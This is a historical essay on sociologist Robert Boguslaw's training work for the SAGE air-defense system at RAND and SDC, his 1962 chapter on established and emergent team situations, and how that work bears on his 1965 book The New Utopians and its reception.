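# Robert Boguslaw: from air-defense system training to The New Utopians and academic sociology

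## What company records show about Boguslaw's air-defense work

Robert Boguslaw was an American sociologist who spent part of the 1950s training staff for the US air-defense system. He worked first for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, that advised the Air Force, and then for the System Development Corporation (SDC), a company that split off from RAND. He later taught at Washington University in St. Louis. In his best-known book, *The New Utopians* (1965), he criticizes the specialists who design large systems of people and machines. Boguslaw had worked among such specialists, which raises the question of how much that experience influenced the book.

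The company's papers contain little about Boguslaw. His name appears on an organization chart from August 1956, on a staff list from early 1957, and in one sentence of *The System Builders*, Baum's 1981 history of the company. Baum calls him "Dr. Robert Boguslaw", which suggests he had a doctorate, but does not give the subject, university or year. The two older documents give only an initial and a surname. None of the three mentions sociology or any job he held before RAND.

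### From radar return to interceptor

The air-defense work itself is much better documented. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, when long-range bombers could already reach the American mainland from bases thousands of miles away. The Air Force had about 150 radar stations to detect them, whose crews passed information by voice and plotted the tracks of aircraft by hand. In 1950 a committee under George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recommended that computers take over much of this work. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed the resulting network of computer centers, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), and IBM built the computers. The first center opened at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey on June 27, 1958, and the last in 1961. Baum gives $8 billion as the usual estimate of the total cost, when the whole US defense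 budget was $40 billion.

SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a direction center where a crew watched radar data and directed interceptors (fighter aircraft sent up to meet an intruder). When a radar detected an aircraft, equipment digitized the return and sent it by telephone line to the direction center. A computer there combined the returns from the sector's radars into tracks, one for each flight, and compared them with the flight plans pilots had filed. The tracks appeared on the crew's screens within a fraction of a second after the radar detected the aircraft. A second, identical computer was kept ready in case the first failed.

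Most flights matched a flight plan. When one did not, the console operators had to decide whether to treat it as an unknown and whether to send an interceptor to look. An operator aimed a light gun at the blip on the screen, and the computer displayed the aircraft's altitude, speed and direction, along with several points where an interceptor could meet it. The computer then helped the crew choose a weapon and guide it to the target, either by sending directions to a fighter pilot or by steering a missile from the ground.

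A SAGE direction center was a windowless concrete building with walls six feet thick. Its hundred or so consoles filled several dim, blue-lit rooms on the second floor, one for air surveillance, another for directing weapons and so on, with the command post on the floor above. F. N. Marzocco, a psychologist at RAND, put the crew at more than a hundred officers and airmen, counting only those in air-defense jobs, in an internal history from October 1956 that now opens SDC's *Some Documents of Historical Interest*. He also noted that SAGE needed more people than the manual system had, even though it handed many human tasks to machines. Crew members also needed more skill and closer coordination, which they had to be taught.

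### Training whole crews

RAND already had a method that had begun as research. In 1950 the psychologist John L. Kennedy proposed a study of how groups behave under stress when they work with machines. He and three colleagues, two of them psychologists, rented space behind a billiard hall in Santa Monica and built a near-copy of the Air Force's direction center at Tacoma, Washington. Their first crew, 28 college students, staffed it from February to June 1952. The students coped however hard the simulated attacks became, and they did better than the professional crews the researchers had watched in the field. That comparison was loose, but an Air Force crew improved in the same way when it trained in the laboratory eight hours a day for about five weeks in early 1953.

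The researchers attributed the improvement to how they ran the sessions. They had the whole crew work together against a threat that kept changing, and gradually raised the difficulty. Immediately afterward, they showed the crew its results and discussed its performance as a group rather than individual mistakes. Participants became absorbed in the exercises. Baum repeats the researchers' story of an officer who broke his leg stepping off a platform during an attack. The crew kept working, so the experimenters did not notice the accident for about ten minutes. The officer returned the next day in a cast.

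In August 1953 the Air Force gave RAND a contract, initially worth $1.2 million, to turn the experiment into a System Training Program and install it in one air division in southern California. In October 1954 it approved the program for about 150 sites. RAND's computers calculated the flight paths of an imaginary raid amid ordinary air traffic, and a special camera recorded them on film. At the radar station, another device converted the film into blips on the crew's own scopes. Scripts supplied the telephone messages that the crew would have received from outside. A team on site recorded what the crew did, and the crew then reviewed its performance. By June 1960 the program could support an exercise with 15,000 participants across North America without flying any aircraft.

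The program needed specialists at the stations who could run an exercise and lead the discussion afterward. Marzocco counted fifteen stationed in the field by 1956. In each of the nine remaining air divisions, about seven specialists would spend five weeks installing the program, and two would stay permanently.

In the spring of 1955 the Air Force also asked RAND to take on a second, larger job, supplying the computer programs for SAGE once Lincoln Laboratory had written the first versions. RAND's managers and trustees felt that this would conflict with the organization's main purpose, research, but they agreed because they saw no other contractor able to do it. The training project became its own division in September 1955, with about 300 people, and was named the System Development Division in December. A year later it was larger than the rest of RAND combined. RAND's trustees voted on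 October 20, 1956, to make it a separate nonprofit company, and on December 1, 1957, the System Development Corporation took over the Air Force contract with about 1,800 employees. According to Baum, almost all of them came from the division and kept the same jobs and supervisors. Boguslaw was among the employees who moved to the new company.

### Bogie Tech

Boguslaw's part in this was to train the instructors. Baum writes that a course for field training specialists began in Santa Monica "as early as September 1955" and soon grew into a school that many early employees attended. They called it "Bogie Tech" after Boguslaw, its founder and "indefatigable teacher". Baum does not describe the syllabus or give the number of students, and the book's index has no other entry for Boguslaw.

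September is a plausible date to start preparing people, because the equipment for the field stations had arrived late and, by Marzocco's account, the group responsible for installing the program had no real installation work until the end of October 1955. But the only source for the date is Baum, who joined SDC in 1958 and was writing a quarter of a century after the events. Baum's chronology can be off by some weeks. *The System Builders* puts the meeting at which the Air Force asked RAND to program SAGE on April 2, 1955, whereas Marzocco, writing only eighteen months after the event, has a telephone call on April 7 and a meeting on April 20–22. Marzocco also mentions a "School and Training Aids" group within the project as early as December 1954. Boguslaw may have belonged to this group or built his school on what it left behind, but Marzocco names none of its members.

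Firmer evidence comes from a document of the time, the *Organization Chart* of the System Development Division (SDD), dated August 1, 1956. R. Boguslaw is listed first under "Internal SDD Training Group", followed by a secretary and six others, including W. I. Pelton, M. A. Robinson and J. W. Tarwater. The chart gives him no title, but it lists the heads of other units in the same position, so he very probably ran the group. This is consistent with Baum's description of him as a founder and teacher.

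The chart places Boguslaw's group among the administrative units, near personnel and recruiting. The division's separate Training Department, under the psychologist Launor Carter, planned, installed and maintained the exercises for Air Force crews. Boguslaw's group trained the company's own staff, who then trained the crews at the direction centers. He must have known in detail what happened in an exercise, since he prepared the people who would conduct it, but neither the chart nor Baum shows him working directly with a crew.

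The company records also do not connect Boguslaw with the division's programmers, whose training Baum describes as a separate and much larger operation on the other side of the country. Between 1955 and 1957, some 700 employees learned to program in Lexington, Massachusetts, and Kingston, New York. The first of them took only an eight-week IBM course on the SAGE computer. In January 1957 the company added eight weeks on the SAGE programs, and by the middle of that year it was teaching the whole course, in Santa Monica as well as Lexington. Students had six hours of lectures a day, two hours of study with instructors, and homework. The System Development Division chart shows a separate "Internal Training" unit in the Programming Department, with "To be assigned" in place of a name. Boguslaw, who later wrote a book about system designers, had programmers as colleagues, but the company papers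 contain no sign that he wrote programs or taught anyone else to.

A third document suggests that Boguslaw had some standing in the organization. In a memo of February 12, 1957, the division's two chiefs, William Biel and M. O. Kappler, announced the SDD Staff, a consultative body that would meet every four to six weeks to discuss management's plans and air differing points of view. Department and group heads were members by virtue of their posts. The chiefs and department heads chose the other members, looking for people who had contributed significantly to the program, had served for some time and could give "mature and sound advice". Boguslaw is on the first membership list, which the SDC collection prints after the memo, but the list does not show whether he was chosen or belonged by virtue of his post. It has more than eighty names, from a division of about 1,270 people, including Robinson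 and Tarwater from his training group and the heads of programming and engineering.

### Social scientists in a defense company

A sociologist was not very out of place in this company. Psychologists had started the System Training Program, and one of them, Biel, was joint head of the division and then vice president of SDC. The company recruited for the training work on university campuses and at professional conventions. By 1959, according to Baum, SDC had become one of the largest private employers of social scientists in the United States. Its Human Factors Department had about 500 people, of whom 130 held doctorates, 110 in psychology and 20 in what Baum calls allied fields. Another 30 people with doctorates worked in management and administration elsewhere in the company.

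The figures also show how far psychology dominated. Baum does not say whether Boguslaw was still there in 1959 and counted as a member of the department, but if so, he would have been one of the 20. The social scientists did not mix easily with the rest of the staff. SDC at first grouped employees by profession, and Baum writes that this widened the gap between the academically minded human factors PhDs and the more practical data processors. Kappler, by then SDC's president, reorganized the company in February 1958 partly to get the two groups working together. If Boguslaw was still on the staff, he would have seen that division from the social scientists' side.

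It is harder to establish what Boguslaw did at SDC after his name appeared on the 1957 list, and when he left. *The System Builders* names several employees who left for government posts and other institutions in 1962 and 1963, but not Boguslaw. Its list of books by SDC staff includes titles from 1963, 1964 and 1967 but omits *The New Utopians*. The omission is weak evidence about when he left, because Baum was listing books meant to explain computer systems to a wide audience, and a critique of the people who designed them may not have seemed to fit. *A simulation vehicle for studying national policy formation* (Boguslaw, Davis and Glick, 1966) appeared in the journal *Behavioral Science*, and its second author, Robert H. Davis, has the same name as a member of SDC's human factors staff. The paper doesn't establish that Boguslaw was still at SDC in 1966, since joint work can continue after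 colleagues stop sharing an employer, and articles often come out well after the research is done.

The company papers are weakest on what Boguslaw thought of his job. Baum's team taped more than a hundred interviews, in which SAGE veterans recalled high morale and a fascinating project. Boguslaw is not among the eleven former SDC employees thanked in the preface for giving their time to the book, and the sentence about Bogie Tech does not quote him. His views have to come from his own publications, beginning with technical papers on how crews deal with situations that nobody had specified in advance.

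## What his technical papers say about teams and simulation

The main source for Boguslaw's views on teams before *The New Utopians* is "Team Functions and Training", a chapter he wrote with E. H. Porter. It appeared in Robert Gagné's *Psychological Principles in System Development* (1962), a book on using psychology to build large systems. Boguslaw and Porter discuss what a team is, what it has to do and how to train it. Dyer's *Annotated Bibliography and State-of-the-Art Review of the Field of Team Training* (1986), a survey for the US Army, summarizes the chapter.

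Boguslaw and Porter defined a team as a "relationship in which people generate and use work procedures" to deal with machines and with one another in pursuit of the system's objectives. On this view, a crew makes up some of its procedures as well as following the ones it receives. Team training can then be any experience that changes a team's functions, organization or performance. They thought traditional training was much narrower, because trainers took the machines and procedures as given and tried only to make people better at carrying out the procedures. They regarded this as training the components of a team, because it ignored how the components affect one another.

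### Established and emergent situations

Training people in fixed procedures makes sense if the designers of a system know what its crew will face. Boguslaw and Porter called a situation of this kind established, and one that escapes such planning emergent. Nieva, Fleishman and Rieck (1985), in *Team Dimensions*, another review for the Army, quote their definitions, which have three conditions each. In plainer words, they are:

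| | Established situation | Emergent situation |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Planners can specify and predict every condition that matters for action | Planners have not specified every such condition |
| System | Planners can specify and predict every state of the system that matters for action | The system's state does not match the predictions people relied on |
| Consequences | Research methods or records are good enough to state the probable results of each possible action | Existing methods of analysis give no solution |

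The two definitions are not exact opposites. A situation is established if planners can specify its conditions, but the first condition for an emergent one is that they have not done so. That condition therefore covers both dangers that nobody could have predicted and dangers that designers could have analyzed but overlooked. This fits Dyer's summary, which also says that designers formally plan for established situations and are more likely to ignore emergent ones. Some cases are mixed, such as a crew whose equipment works as predicted in surroundings that nobody planned for. Boguslaw and Porter allowed for these, since they held that any team may face situations ranging from established to emergent.

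An invented case in a direction center illustrates the difference. On a quiet night, a single aircraft appears that matches no flight plan. The crew follows its procedure for this. An operator marks the track as unknown and checks its altitude and speed, and the crew sends an interceptor to look. All three conditions for an established situation hold. The environment contains nothing new, because the designers expected some aircraft to arrive without a flight plan. The radars, the computer and the interceptor are working as the crew expects. The computer can calculate where the two aircraft will meet, and the crew can tell from records of earlier interceptions what usually happens next.

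Training in fixed procedures suits this kind of work. Gagné made a similar point about individual jobs in another 1962 publication, which Dyer also summarizes. People learning to put a radar set into operation already know how to turn dials and set switches. They need to learn the order of the steps, and a list of the steps helps more than practicing the movements.

Now suppose that a hundred bombers approach from several directions and that a radar covering part of their route stops working. The designers planned for raids, but not for this many aircraft on these routes during a radar failure, so they have not specified every condition that matters. The system is also no longer in the state the crew relied on, because part of the sector is blank and the last tracks from the failed radar are some minutes old. The crew could send interceptors into the gap, where they may find nothing, or hold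 them back to protect a city. They have no formula or record from which to work out which choice would stop more bombers.

A crew that has learned only the procedure for an unidentified aircraft will apply it to each track in turn. The operators watching the busiest part of the sector will soon fall behind, while those watching the blank part have little to do. Somebody has to notice this and reassign the work. If an operator estimates where the bombers in the gap have gone, the people directing the interceptors need to know that these positions are guesses. Each person's correct action depends on what the others have just decided, so nobody can memorize it beforehand.

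Designers can write a procedure for a single failure that they foresee, such as the loss of a radar. SAGE's spare computer is an example of this kind of planning, which turns an emergent situation into an established one. But attacks and breakdowns can combine in far more ways than anyone can write procedures for, and an enemy has good reason to look for the combinations that the planners missed.

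### Preparing a crew for the unforeseen

Boguslaw and Porter listed five ways to deal with emergent situations: selecting a good manager, selecting suitable equipment and facilities, writing policy guides, improving systems analysis and computer technology, and training the team. Better analysis can reduce the number of emergent situations, and a good manager or a well-trained team can act in those that remain.

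Boguslaw and Porter wanted this training to go beyond each person's own job and teach members the team's goals and how their jobs depended on one another. Members also had to learn to analyze their own and their teammates' errors, to sense an overload and adjust to it, and to act in emergent situations. In the example, sensing an overload means noticing that the operators in the busy area are falling behind, and adjusting means giving some of their tracks to people at idle consoles. Dyer adds that error analysis should be taught because it is easy in a team to blame someone else or a piece of equipment, and people who do this do not learn to avoid the mistake.

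This program assumes that a crew can learn to reorganize its own work. RAND had evidence for this from experiments at its Systems Research Laboratory from 1952 to 1954, which led to the System Training Program. Kennedy's three colleagues there were the psychologists Robert Chapman and William Biel and the mathematician Allen Newell. Boguslaw did not co-write their main report, and the company's papers do not show that he worked in the laboratory.

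The researchers asked whether people could learn to improve the performance of a whole system and, if so, what they learned. They gave the crew of their simulated center as much freedom of action as a real crew would have. Each of the four experiments used a different crew, involved about forty men and lasted about six weeks, although Baum's figure for the student crew is lower. The operators read their radar picture from sheets of printer paper rather than screens, with the digit 1 standing for an aircraft. Newell (1955), in *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II*, discussed the problem of building surroundings that suited the crew's task but gave the researchers enough control to collect useful data.

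The four crews learned to handle several times their original load. In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959), the researchers concluded that complex systems perform as desired only if people design and manage them for "operational flexibility". Organizations could achieve this by using their members' ability to learn. To explain what the crews had done, they compared a crew to an organism, which adapts its resources to its surroundings.

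The increase in load is impressive, but the psychologists constantly had to intervene in the simulated system they were observing and struggled to keep their distance from it, according to the abstract of *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historical paper on the experiments. The crews also got harder tasks and reports of their results together, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributed. In a later study described by Dyer, Alexander, Kepner and Tregoe (1962) tested the effect of the reports separately by varying how much information about their performance air-defense crews received in the discussion after an exercise. Crews that got this information improved on practically every measure, while the others performed about the same as before.

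### Jamming the radars

SDC soon had to train SAGE crews to deal with radar jamming, which its own specialists did not understand. H. McIlvaine Parsons, who developed the training with colleagues at SDC in 1959 and 1960, describes the work in *Improving Team Performance*, the proceedings of a RAND workshop (Goldin and Thorndyke 1980). Soviet bombers could jam a radar so that it showed their direction but not their distance, or drop strips of aluminum foil that produced false echoes. SAGE crews had no training against either tactic. Parsons's team therefore began by finding out what jamming did to the system. For nine weeks they fed simulated attacks through two radars into a direction center not in operational use, with Air Force personnel at the consoles.

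The tests showed that the radar sites were crucial. More than 43 percent of the people who would be busy in such an attack worked there, and earlier SAGE exercises had left them out. By May 1960 the team had trained more than 2,000 officers and airmen at ten direction centers and fifteen radar sites.

Parsons found that discussion after an exercise was not enough, because the crews knew too little about jamming to work out good procedures by themselves. Instructors explained events over a loudspeaker and coached operators during the exercise. They sometimes switched off the simulated jamming so operators could see the tracks underneath and judge their own countermeasures. Parsons also warned that crews can invent wrong procedures as well as right ones. There should have been a systematic way to test these inventions and pass the good ones on to other crews, but the System Training Program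 recorded very few of them.

No source connects Boguslaw with the jamming exercises, but they show the kind of problem SDC's training specialists were working on shortly before the 1962 chapter. They also qualify the RAND result, because a crew may learn to use a system flexibly and still need someone who understands the new danger better than the crew does.

### Doubts about team training

Other researchers questioned the value of training the team as a whole. Briggs and Johnston, who studied crews for Navy combat information centers, reported in 1967 that there was no direct evidence that it worked better than individual training. By Dyer's account, they found that teams did better after individual training when the work required little interaction, and about equally well after either kind when it required a lot. They also thought that flexible procedures could help teams adapt to a heavier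 load, but that stricter rules sometimes led to better performance in unusual circumstances such as emergencies.

This last finding is awkward for Boguslaw and Porter, because their kind of training should help most in an emergency. They had already argued that studying a team's established functions could reveal little about how to prepare it for overloads and sudden breakdowns. That answers only part of the objection, since Briggs and Johnston's studies included work under time pressure. But an emergency isn't necessarily emergent in Boguslaw and Porter's sense. If planners have foreseen an engine fire and know what to do about it, the crew should probably follow the checklist. Strict rules are riskier when the planners were wrong about the state of the system.

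At the RAND workshop, William Rizzo of the Naval Training Equipment Center used a comparison from baseball to argue for the importance of individual skill. He said that a professional shortstop and a professional second baseman picked at random will probably work well together with very little adjustment. He expected that raising each member's skill would greatly improve Navy teams. But he did not think individual skill was enough, and he explained why using the distinction between established and emergent situations. In an established situation, coordination mostly means following procedures, which instructors can teach like any other procedure. In an emergent one, it looks more like improvisation, which Rizzo found "more elusive".

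### Later use and the problem of measurement

The distinction became fairly common in military research on teams, and some of the first people to build on it also worked at SDC. In a 1965 company report on training for computerized air defense, Alexander and Cooperband proposed that teams learn differently in the two kinds of situation. In an established situation, a team learns the right response to each signal. In an emergent one, it behaves more like an organism, as the RAND researchers had suggested. It learns how its surroundings work while making and testing new plans for dealing with them.

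Nieva and colleagues treated the distinction as a matter of degree. They thought two features of a task largely determine how much teamwork it needs. One is how much members depend on one another. The other, which they called task emergence, is how far members' roles, strategies and working conditions are open rather than fixed in advance. They did not develop a way to measure task emergence. Their sample rating scale is for coordination, and they guessed that the amount needed would be 1 or 2 out of 7 for a team of snowplow drivers and 5 or 6 for a construction crew.

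Dyer writes that researchers had not really used Alexander and Cooperband's theory to develop training programs, and suspects that one obstacle was the lack of any procedure for telling emergent tasks from established ones. If the two call for different training, an instructor has to know which kind a crew will face.

Dyer does point to one experiment that suggests the difference matters. Hackman, Brousseau and Weiss (1976) had small groups assemble electrical components, requiring some to discuss their strategy first and others to start work at once. The groups that talked first did better when members had received different information about the task, so that the best approach was not obvious, but they did worse when everyone had the same information and the approach was obvious. Dyer suggests that military teams might benefit from discussing their strategy before emergent tasks but not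 before established ones. This is only a hypothesis, because the experimenters did not study military teams or tasks that were emergent in Boguslaw and Porter's sense.

A team's handling of an emergent situation is also difficult to judge. An instructor can score a fixed procedure by checking whether each person carried out the steps correctly. Goldin and Thorndyke note that no such specific criteria exist for teams whose procedures and goals are unclear. Parsons had met a practical version of this problem at SDC. In ordinary SAGE exercises, instructors could use identification numbers to match the tracks on the screens with the aircraft in the script. When an exercise included jamming, they could not do this and had to compare the screens with maps and lists of where the aircraft should have been. In 1979, Navy instructors in San Diego used a cruder method, adding up the grades for individual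 positions and then adjusting the total by what Larry Nowell, a former instructor, called a "fudge factor" for their impression of the team.

Boguslaw later worked on a simulation himself, in the 1966 paper on national policy formation with Davis and Glick. That paper came out a year after *The New Utopians*, so his 1962 chapter with Porter is better evidence of what he thought before the book. In it, they wrote that system designers tend to neglect situations they have not specified and that trainers were wrong to take machines and procedures as given. The RAND researchers had already argued for flexible systems in 1959. Defense researchers were therefore concerned with the unforeseen several years before Boguslaw's book, although their purpose was to make the systems work better.

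## How defense work appears in The New Utopians

In their 1962 chapter, Boguslaw and Porter criticized designers and trainers in order to improve team performance. In *The New Utopians*, published by Prentice-Hall in 1965, Boguslaw examined how such designers were affecting society. The title is his name for system designers and related specialists, who were planning new social arrangements through technology.

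A classical utopia, such as Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), describes a whole imaginary society, down to its working hours and property rules. Boguslaw argues that system designers resemble utopian writers. When designers decide how people, machines and rules will work together, they also decide much about how people will live. But they work with machines and procedures, and they often leave human values unexamined. A utopian writer has to imagine what would make life good, while a designer can work toward a goal set by a customer, such as more interceptions or a smaller payroll.

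Another difference, according to the biologist von Bertalanffy (1968) in *General System Theory*, is that the classic utopians' ideas stayed in their books, whereas Boguslaw's new utopians were working on a real new world. This makes unexamined values more serious, because a crew has to work in the system it gets and can't set it aside as a reader can a book.

The charge about values does not fit everyone in the field. Charles Hitch of RAND, an early leader in systems analysis, wrote in 1960 that RAND had never begun a major system study with satisfactory objectives already defined. He thought the purpose of such a study was to learn about objectives. Hoos (1967), in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems*, cites this view but adds that an analyst's idea of the objective can influence even a cost-benefit comparison. An analyst may therefore think hard about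 goals without consulting the people affected.

### Beyond air defense

SDC itself planned to apply its methods to civilian problems. In 1959 it held a conference on management control for its experts and visitors from large companies. *Lost In Translation* (Haigh, 2002) describes the conference from its transcripts. SDC called itself "The Total Systems Company" on its letterhead. With income from SAGE, it promised to spend half a million dollars a year on management research. Its president, Kappler, said the company had learned to provide aids for military decisions and that business problems should be open to a similar approach.

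Warren Alberts, a vice president of United Airlines and one of the skeptical visitors, compared a business to a missile and explained where the comparison failed. Managers, he said, ride on the missile instead of sitting in a bombproof control room. The people and machines that propel it vary constantly, and nobody ever sees the target. Alberts wanted to replace the word "control" with "information" because he thought "control" caused trouble when people applied it too literally to human systems.

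Governments were more receptive. California paid aerospace companies to study crime, waste management, mass transportation, information storage and, later, social welfare. Governor Edmund Brown had suggested that the know-how for putting a man on the moon could help Dad get to work on time. Hoos, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed the work. The companies' engineers might receive titles such as "chief of socio-economic studies" when, at best, they had minored in the subject as undergraduates. Von Bertalanffy notes that by 1967 a Canadian premier had written the systems approach into his political platform.

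These developments make Boguslaw's comparison with utopias more than a figure of speech. Companies that had designed weapons were offering to redesign public services, and some politicians welcomed them. The 1959 conference shows that SDC's management had such ambitions several years before the book, but not what Boguslaw thought of them at the time.

### Four approaches to design

Boguslaw distinguishes four ways of designing a system by what the designer starts from. The formalist approach starts from an explicit model, the heuristic approach from guiding principles, the operating unit approach from human or mechanical components with set characteristics, and the ad hoc approach from the existing system. All four have counterparts in air defense, and some speakers at SDC's conference were close to one or another of them, though they did not use Boguslaw's terms.

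The formalist approach is most clearly connected to Boguslaw's earlier work. Hoos quotes a passage from page 53 of the book on what a designer needs for a complete mathematical model of a real system. The designer must have accurately predicted the range of situations in which people may have to act, and must determine "that the various states of the system have been accurately predicted". There must also be mathematical or analytic techniques that can solve the model.

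These are almost exactly the 1962 chapter's three conditions for an established situation, in the same order: the environment, the system and the consequences of action. Only the last is narrower, because a mathematical model needs a method of solution, whereas in 1962 good records could be enough to establish an action's probable consequences. Boguslaw had turned a test for deciding how to train a crew into one for deciding when a designer can rely on a model.

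Calculating where an interceptor will meet a bomber is a simple case. The computer can solve the problem if the designers know how both aircraft can move and the radar is working. If an enemy jams the radar, the model may still produce an answer, but one based on a false position.

Hoos thinks engineers can meet Boguslaw's conditions when they design missiles and rockets, but nobody can meet them in social affairs, where too many important things are hard to measure. She gives a radar network as an example of a physical system, with tangible parts and identifiable outputs. Boguslaw had reason to be less confident about radar networks, because SAGE's crews faced an enemy who would try to surprise the planners. By his test, a defense system can also be impossible to model completely, so this criticism applies to military systems themselves, not only to the use of military methods in civilian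 life.

At SDC's conference, Alan Rowe, who headed the company's research on management controls, took a position close to the formalist one. Rowe wanted to discover fundamental laws of management through experiments but saw no way to run them in the real world. As Haigh describes the plan, researchers would start with computer simulations and only later gather data from real companies to check and enrich the model.

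H. Ford Dickie of General Electric objected that it would be foolish to wait ten years for a breakthrough when practical tools already existed. His principle was that computers should follow the flow of information about a product through every department that handles it, instead of serving each department separately. This is close to the heuristic approach, since it guides a designer without predicting exactly what the company will do. RAND's method of training crews also relied on principles rather than a formula for how much a crew would improve. A principle remains useful when a complete model is out of reach, but it can be wrong, and its failures are harder to predict than a model's.

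In the operating unit approach, designers specify what each component must do, then find or prepare people and machines that can do it. A direction center needed a computer that could combine radar returns quickly enough and operators who could work the consoles. Boguslaw had experience supplying such components, because his school prepared instructors for particular jobs at the stations. But he and Porter had criticized trainers for treating a crew as a set of separate components.

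Dickie's call for "smaller, cleaner projects" is closer to the ad hoc approach. He thought such projects would motivate people better and produce useful results sooner. SDC's preparation of SAGE crews for jamming was similar, since it started from the existing equipment and crews. The ad hoc approach keeps designers in touch with a real organization, but they may also keep arrangements that nobody would choose if starting again.

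Dickie combined more than one approach. He wanted small practical projects, but his principle would eventually have linked all of a product's information inside the computer. Boguslaw's four categories are therefore more useful for comparing design decisions than for sorting designers.

### The designer's power

Boguslaw argues that whoever sets a system's categories and permitted responses has power over its users, because those choices limit what users can do. This is true even if the designer gives no orders and does not want power. The argument applies to all four approaches.

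Suppose a program lets an operator in a direction center label an aircraft only as friendly, hostile or unknown. The operator sees what is probably an airliner with a broken radio. No label fits, so the operator chooses "unknown", and the officers directing the interceptors see the same label they would see for a possible bomber. The person who chose the three labels, perhaps years earlier and in another state, has affected what the officers do next.

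In public policy the analyst has a similar influence. Hoos explains that the analyst decides whose costs and whose benefits to count, and can bias a study by choosing the alternatives, the variables in the model and the goal. An official can then choose freely from the options in the report without learning that there were others.

Designers can reasonably reply that operators can override a system and designers can revise it. SAGE left the decision to send an interceptor to the crew, and the operator in the example can telephone the officers about the airliner. But in a large raid, there is no time to do this for every track. An override also depends on the operator knowing something that the program leaves out. If the computer mistakenly combined two aircraft into one track, the crew might have no reason to question it.

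Even people with full authority to reject a system's results may find it hard to do so. California's officials could have rejected any of the studies they bought, but by Hoos's account, administrators were often impressed by figures and formulas and reluctant to show ignorance by asking questions. She reports that people had changed the computer specialists' old saying about bad data from "Garbage In, Garbage Out" to "Garbage In, Gospel Out".

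The argument from revision is stronger, because SDC did revise its SAGE exercises to prepare crews for jamming. But the company's specialists decided what to test and change. Revision can make a design much better without giving its users more control over it. Revision can also be expensive. In California, contractors called their studies a "first cut" and offered to refine them if the state awarded them another contract.

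Boguslaw's claim needs a different qualification: customers have power too. Hoos found that companies tended to repeat government officials' very detailed requests item by item, while vague requests produced vague proposals. The customer's wording could therefore limit a study before any designer had started work.

Private companies could also refuse. An airman could not turn down SAGE the way General Electric could turn down SDC, so designers probably had the most power over users who worked under orders, as air-defense crews did. According to Haigh, no company succeeded in building the grand information systems that consultants and computer makers promoted in the 1960s, which were supposed to serve every level of management. But he concludes that the corporate specialists who promoted these systems still gained a better reputation with management and more authority over their companies'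 computers.

### What came from defense work

The conditions on page 53 are the best evidence that Boguslaw's defense work influenced the book, but he may share the credit with Porter, who co-wrote the 1962 chapter.

That chapter's list of five ways to deal with emergent situations may be another trace of defense work. Better systems analysis resembles the formalist approach, policy guides resemble the heuristic one, and choosing a suitable manager and suitable equipment resembles the operating unit approach. The fifth item, team training, doesn't clearly match any approach, and no item clearly matches the ad hoc approach. The overlap suggests a connection to defense work, but someone with no knowledge of air defense could also divide up the subject in this way.

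Defense work is a less convincing source for the book's concern about machines replacing people. McLuhan and Nevitt (1972), in *Ultima Laputa*, describe the new utopians as interested in "people substitutes" and increasingly looking for solutions that need fewer people and give those who remain less responsibility. SAGE, however, had needed more people than the manual system. A writer who relied only on experience of air defense might have concluded that automation requires more people.

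The public debate on automation offered a more direct source for this concern. By 1963 there were 20,000 computers in use in the United States. Commentary's *automation and the state* reported a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technological advance had eliminated more than a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959, though others disputed that automation was destroying jobs. Dissent's *Cybernation*, written while Kennedy was president, considered how many millions of industrial workers would lose their jobs. The title is a term that a writer named Michael used for automation and computers together. It covered machines that make decisions as well as those that do physical work, so the debate already included the kind of computer Boguslaw knew from SAGE.

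Boguslaw could also have found new utopians in ordinary business magazines, where advertisements made similar promises to managers. In 1965, the year his book appeared, Univac ran a series of computer advertisements in *Fortune* and *Business Week*. One showed a company's sprawling organization chart compressed into a single reel of tape and promised that scattered operations could be controlled centrally and "painlessly". Haigh traces such plans mainly to corporate staff specialists, many of whom had worked on forms, billing and office procedures. These specialists borrowed language and prestige from military systems but were mostly separate from the experts at RAND and SDC.

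The comparison with utopias must also have come from reading, since nothing in the training of air-defense crews would suggest it. The argument about power is closer to the sociology of C. Wright Mills, who had written about the small groups that make the most important decisions in American society. Boguslaw had a similar concern about system designers, who did not hold high office. A reader could agree with all of the 1962 chapter without sharing that concern.

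Boguslaw's defense work therefore does more to explain his account of how designs fail than his worry about designs that succeed. An emergent situation is one that the designers failed to predict, and such failures concerned the Air Force as much as anyone. A system that predicted everything correctly and left its users no choice would be a success by the Air Force's standards, so Boguslaw needed other ideas to explain what was wrong with it.

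### Reception

*The New Utopians* quickly reached military researchers. In 1965, Maynard W. Shelly published a two-page review of it in *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*, a journal for specialists in military supply and planning. Boguslaw was criticizing the work of these specialists, among others.

Other writers soon used the book. Hoos relied on its account of modeling in a paper she gave to the American Astronautical Society in May 1967, where her audience had a professional interest in selling the systems approach. She warned that contractors were overselling quantitative methods, though she did not reject the methods themselves. Von Bertalanffy adopted Boguslaw's name for the designers on the opening page of his introduction, where he wrote that they were creating a "New World, brave or otherwise". He was one of the founders of general system theory and wanted it to change scientific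 thinking as a whole. He feared that systems science would become another technique for fitting people into a social machine. His view was fairly close to Boguslaw's, although he hoped for much more from the idea of a system.

Seligman (1966) used similar language without naming Boguslaw. In a review of a book by the socialist writer Michael Harrington, he described a "new breed of utopians" made up of scientists, engineers, systems men and computer experts who, unlike the gentle dreamers of the past, were close to making their fantasies come true. He may well have taken the comparison from Boguslaw's book, published a year earlier. Seligman was harsher about motives, writing that these people wanted to control others, while Boguslaw's argument works even if designers mean well. He was also more hopeful about the outcome, because he thought people might be too complex and unreliable for the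 designers to succeed.

*The New Utopians* also won the C. Wright Mills Award for 1965. The Society for the Study of Social Problems gives this award each year for a book of social science in the tradition of Mills. It established the award in 1964, according to Wilds (2023) in *Latest SSSP News*, so Boguslaw's book was the second winner, after David Matza's *Delinquency and Drift*. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *C. Wright Mills Award* lists later winners, including studies of the police, street-corner men, a slum and alcoholics on skid row. Boguslaw's book was unusual among these early winners because he studied engineers and planners, a group that most people did not yet think of as a social problem.

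## His academic career and later writing

After SDC, Boguslaw taught at Washington University in St. Louis. The dates when he left SDC, reached St. Louis and retired are uncertain, as are his rank, his courses and any posts at other universities.

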